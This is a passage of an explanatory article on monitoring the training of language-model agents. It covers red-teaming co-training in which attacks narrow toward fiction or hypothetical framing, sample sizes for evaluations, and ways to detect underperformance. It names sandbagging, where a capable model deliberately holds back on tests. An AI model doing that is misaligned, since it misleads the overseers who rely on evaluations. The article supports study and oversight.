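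Developers often monitor a different entropy, which measures how random an agent's own choices are. Oscillation in this entropy is weak evidence that the agent is cycling through strategies. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) found that it repeatedly shot up and gradually subsided while language-model agents were being trained to use tools and interact with external environments. Some bad habits that the agents picked up during the surges, such as duplicating sentences, persisted and accumulated.

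Game transcripts contain more detail than any single number. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two training runs of a language model on Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and conquest. One run improved and the other levelled off. The researchers fed the transcripts to a separate model and used a sparse autoencoder to break that model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. A classifier using 20 of these features could tell the two runs apart fairly well from step 6, while the rewards did not diverge until step 9. The difference came mainly from one feature, which tracked use of the tool that ends a phase of the game. Only the successful run had learned to use that tool.

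This kind of warning is useful because it identifies a behaviour that a developer can check. However, Yan and colleagues already knew which run had failed, and they didn't try the method on a run in progress. They also asked 32 volunteers to tell early transcripts from late ones. Some features helped the volunteers a lot, but others made their guesses worse.

### Attacks that succeed more and vary less

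An attacker can also become more successful by relying on fewer kinds of attack. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed this process through three runs of co-training between a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender. Each run had 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update per round. For each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. It received a reward of 1 for each attack that an automated judge counted as successful and 0 otherwise, so variety earned nothing extra. The defender then trained to refuse attacks that had worked.

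After each attacker update, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. An embedding model converted every attack into a list of numbers, so that attacks with similar wording and meaning were close together. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average distance between the attacks for request $b$ after $u$ updates. The diversity-retention ratio is

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

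Suppose the average distance falls from 0.30 to 0.15 for one request and from 0.20 to 0.15 for another. The ratio is then $0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60$, so the attacker has kept 60% of its original spread.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity ratio after 4 rounds | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Diversity ratio after 8 rounds | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Diversity ratio after 12 rounds | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
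| Success against the frozen defender before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success against the frozen defender after 12 rounds | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The share of requests on which the first attack worked rose by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points, so the attacker clearly improved.

The share of training groups that carried a learning signal, meaning they contained both successes and failures, rose from 0.39 to 0.89. Most of this increase follows from the typical success rate in training, which rose from about 4% to 40%. If every attack had a 4% chance of success, about half of all groups of 16 would contain at least one success. At 40%, almost every group would contain both successes and failures. The share can therefore rise, making the attacker look engaged, while the attacks become more alike. An overseer who used it as the only check on the run's health would have missed this narrowing.

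A single reading of the diversity ratio can also mislead. In run 2, the ratio first rose to 1.66. In run 1, it fell to 0.66 after 16 updates and was back at 0.83 two updates later. The ratio depends partly on attack length, because longer attacks tended to be more similar to each other even before training, and attacks became longer during training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final ratios were 0.68 to 0.72. These still indicate a loss of diversity, but the loss less clearly exceeds Tava's threshold of a quarter.

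The ratio doesn't measure the number of attack strategies either. By the last update, 79% of the successful attacks in run 1 presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. In run 3, four types of attack each accounted for 17% to 32% of successes, yet the two runs had almost the same ratio. An automated method classified the attacks, and nobody checked the classifications by hand.

Tava didn't compare its results with those from a frozen training partner, so the study can't show that co-training caused the narrowing. Attackers may narrow even more without it, as OpenAI reported for an attacker whose defender never learned. Tava also decided when to stop partly because of budget, after seeing the ratio fall below the threshold in all three runs, which makes the final figures look more conclusive than they are. All three runs used the same two starting models and the same 26 test requests,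 and Tava never scored the separate test requests set aside at the start.

### How many games does a test need?

A test repeated during training can be small if it only has to catch large changes. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two agents against each other in a game about claiming squares on a grid. Their win rates against each other stayed near 50%. After 8,000 training games, one agent won 73.5% of its games against a player that moved at random, but after 12,000 it won only 21.6%. About 15 games against the random player at each point would usually have been enough to detect this drop.

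Singh explains the fall as a Nash equilibrium between two narrow strategies. This can't be right if only wins and losses count, because an equilibrium strategy in a fair game scores at least 50% against any opponent. It might be right for the training rewards, which agents also received for locking squares.

Small differences take many more games. Suppose an overseer wants to tell a 55% win rate from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The standard approximation gives

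$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Detecting a difference half as large, 2.5 points, would take four times as many games, or about 3,100. A cross-play matrix of 20 checkpoints by 20 has 400 cells, so playing 780 games in each would take 312,000 games.

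An overseer rarely needs that much precision in every cell. To tell whether a new checkpoint is better than an old one, the overseer only needs to compare their averages against the same opponents. Both averages are uncertain, so detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,560 games per checkpoint, but these can be spread over all the opponents.

| Plan for 20 checkpoints | Games | Difference it can detect |
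|---|---|---|
| Full matrix, 780 games per cell | 312,000 | 55% against 50% in any one cell |
| One side against five fixed opponents, 780 games per pairing | 78,000 | 55% against 50% for any one pairing |
| One side against five fixed opponents, 312 games per pairing | 31,200 | 5 points between two checkpoints' averages |
| Full matrix, 78 games per cell | 31,200 | 5 points between two checkpoints' averages, for either side |

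Pooling alone cuts the number of games the matrix needs by a factor of ten. With fixed opponents, the overseer can start testing at the first checkpoint and keep the same standard throughout. Testing only every fourth checkpoint would reduce the 31,200 games to 7,800. However, pooling makes losses against single opponents hard to see. With 78 games per cell, the test reliably detects a change against one opponent only if the change is at least about 22 points.

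These numbers assume that the games are independent. If two agents always play the same moves from the same starting position, 780 games contain no more information than one. Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. An overseer who runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one. Keeping the overall risk near 5% takes roughly twice as many games per test.

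### Finding the cause of a pattern

When a signal that is easy to monitor changes, the overseer can choose a test whose result would differ under each likely explanation. In the table below, drift includes both random mutations and updates that reward lucky wins.

| What the overseer sees | Possible causes | Test to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Level score, changing behaviour | Escalation, cycling or drift | Play old and new checkpoints against the same opponents. Escalation should bring gains against most of them, and cycling should bring gains that disappear and return. For drift, compare with a short run that has random rewards. |
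| Score that rises and falls | Escalation with a changing leader, or cycling | Compare checkpoints from successive peaks against the same opponents. Under escalation, later peaks should be stronger. |
| Score near 0% or 100%, few mixed groups | Disengagement, or an error in scoring | Check some results by hand, then test the losing side against weaker opponents. If its members now get different scores, the current opponent was too strong to separate them. |
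| Level score, little change in behaviour | A limit on learning, or an opponent that teaches nothing new | Train copies against different opponents and give them all the same test. |
| Changing weights, unchanged outputs | Drift without any effect, or prompts that miss the change | Add prompts from recent matches and compare the outputs again. |
| Rising success, falling diversity | An attack that works widely, or one that exploits the current defender | Try the attacks on defenders from outside the run. |

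More than one cause may be present, and the two sides may differ, so the overseer should run these tests for each side separately.

### When a test starts to steer training

To counter the falling win rate, Singh used the random player as the training opponent in 20% of games. Over ten runs, the agents then beat the random player 77.1% of the time on average. Singh presents this as restored generalisation, but the agents had trained against the random player, so the result shows only that they learned to beat that player. Testing whether they had improved against other opponents would have required a player not used in training.

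A similar problem arises when a measure becomes part of the reward. The problem-setting model in *R-Zero* loses reward for writing similarly worded questions in the same batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that this penalty fell during training even though new questions became more like those from earlier rounds. *R-Diverse* compares the procedures needed to solve the questions, and also compares new questions with old ones. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score to 52.6%, compared with 49.1% for *R-Zero*. But its measure of repetition is also part of the reward, so an overseer would need a separate one to check for repetition.

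Two other recent proposals involve the same trade-off. Shi and colleagues keep a "marker" individual across generations and base each opponent's fitness partly on its result against the marker. This gives training a steadier standard than current opponents do, but every surviving agent has been selected partly for beating the marker. Wang and colleagues use their stall signal to change how strongly training encourages common and rare outcomes. Their models then did better against three outside language models. This is better evidence of improvement than a rise in match entropy would be, because the method raises match entropy directly.

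A test can lose its independence even if it never affects the reward, because developers can use it to choose checkpoints. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each plays 100 games against an opponent that it beats half the time. The highest-scoring checkpoint will win about 59 games on average, by luck. If the developer picks that checkpoint and reports 59%, the figure is too high. New games against the same opponent would correct for the luck, but they would not show whether repeatedly choosing checkpoints this way had favoured agents that exploit that opponent.

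A developer can therefore use one set of opponents for routine monitoring and keep another set for rare, important decisions. Using the second set weakens it too, so the developer should record each use. An outside auditor could hold the second set to make accidental use less likely.

### Agents that perform below their ability

Even an independent test with plenty of games measures only how well the agent performs. If an agent could beat an opponent 90% of the time but plays only well enough to win 60%, the result will be near 60%. More games will make that figure more precise but won't bring it closer to 90%. The agent may underperform because it has a poor prompt or too little time to search, or because training rewarded it for going easy on its opponent, as with the chess players who all lose as black. A capable model might also hold back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

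None of the measures in this section corrects for a gap between an agent's ability and its performance. Output distances and diversity ratios depend on what the agent produces, and match results depend on the moves it chooses. An overseer could still see improvement between checkpoints if the gap stayed constant, but if it grew as fast as the agent's ability, its score would stay flat even against a fixed opponent.

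A developer can look for such a gap by giving the agent more search time, better instructions or a short period of training on the test task. A sudden jump in the score suggests that the agent could already do more than the earlier test showed, especially if the extra training was too brief to teach the skill from scratch. If the score doesn't rise, the agent may have reached its limit, or the developer may not have found what was holding it back.
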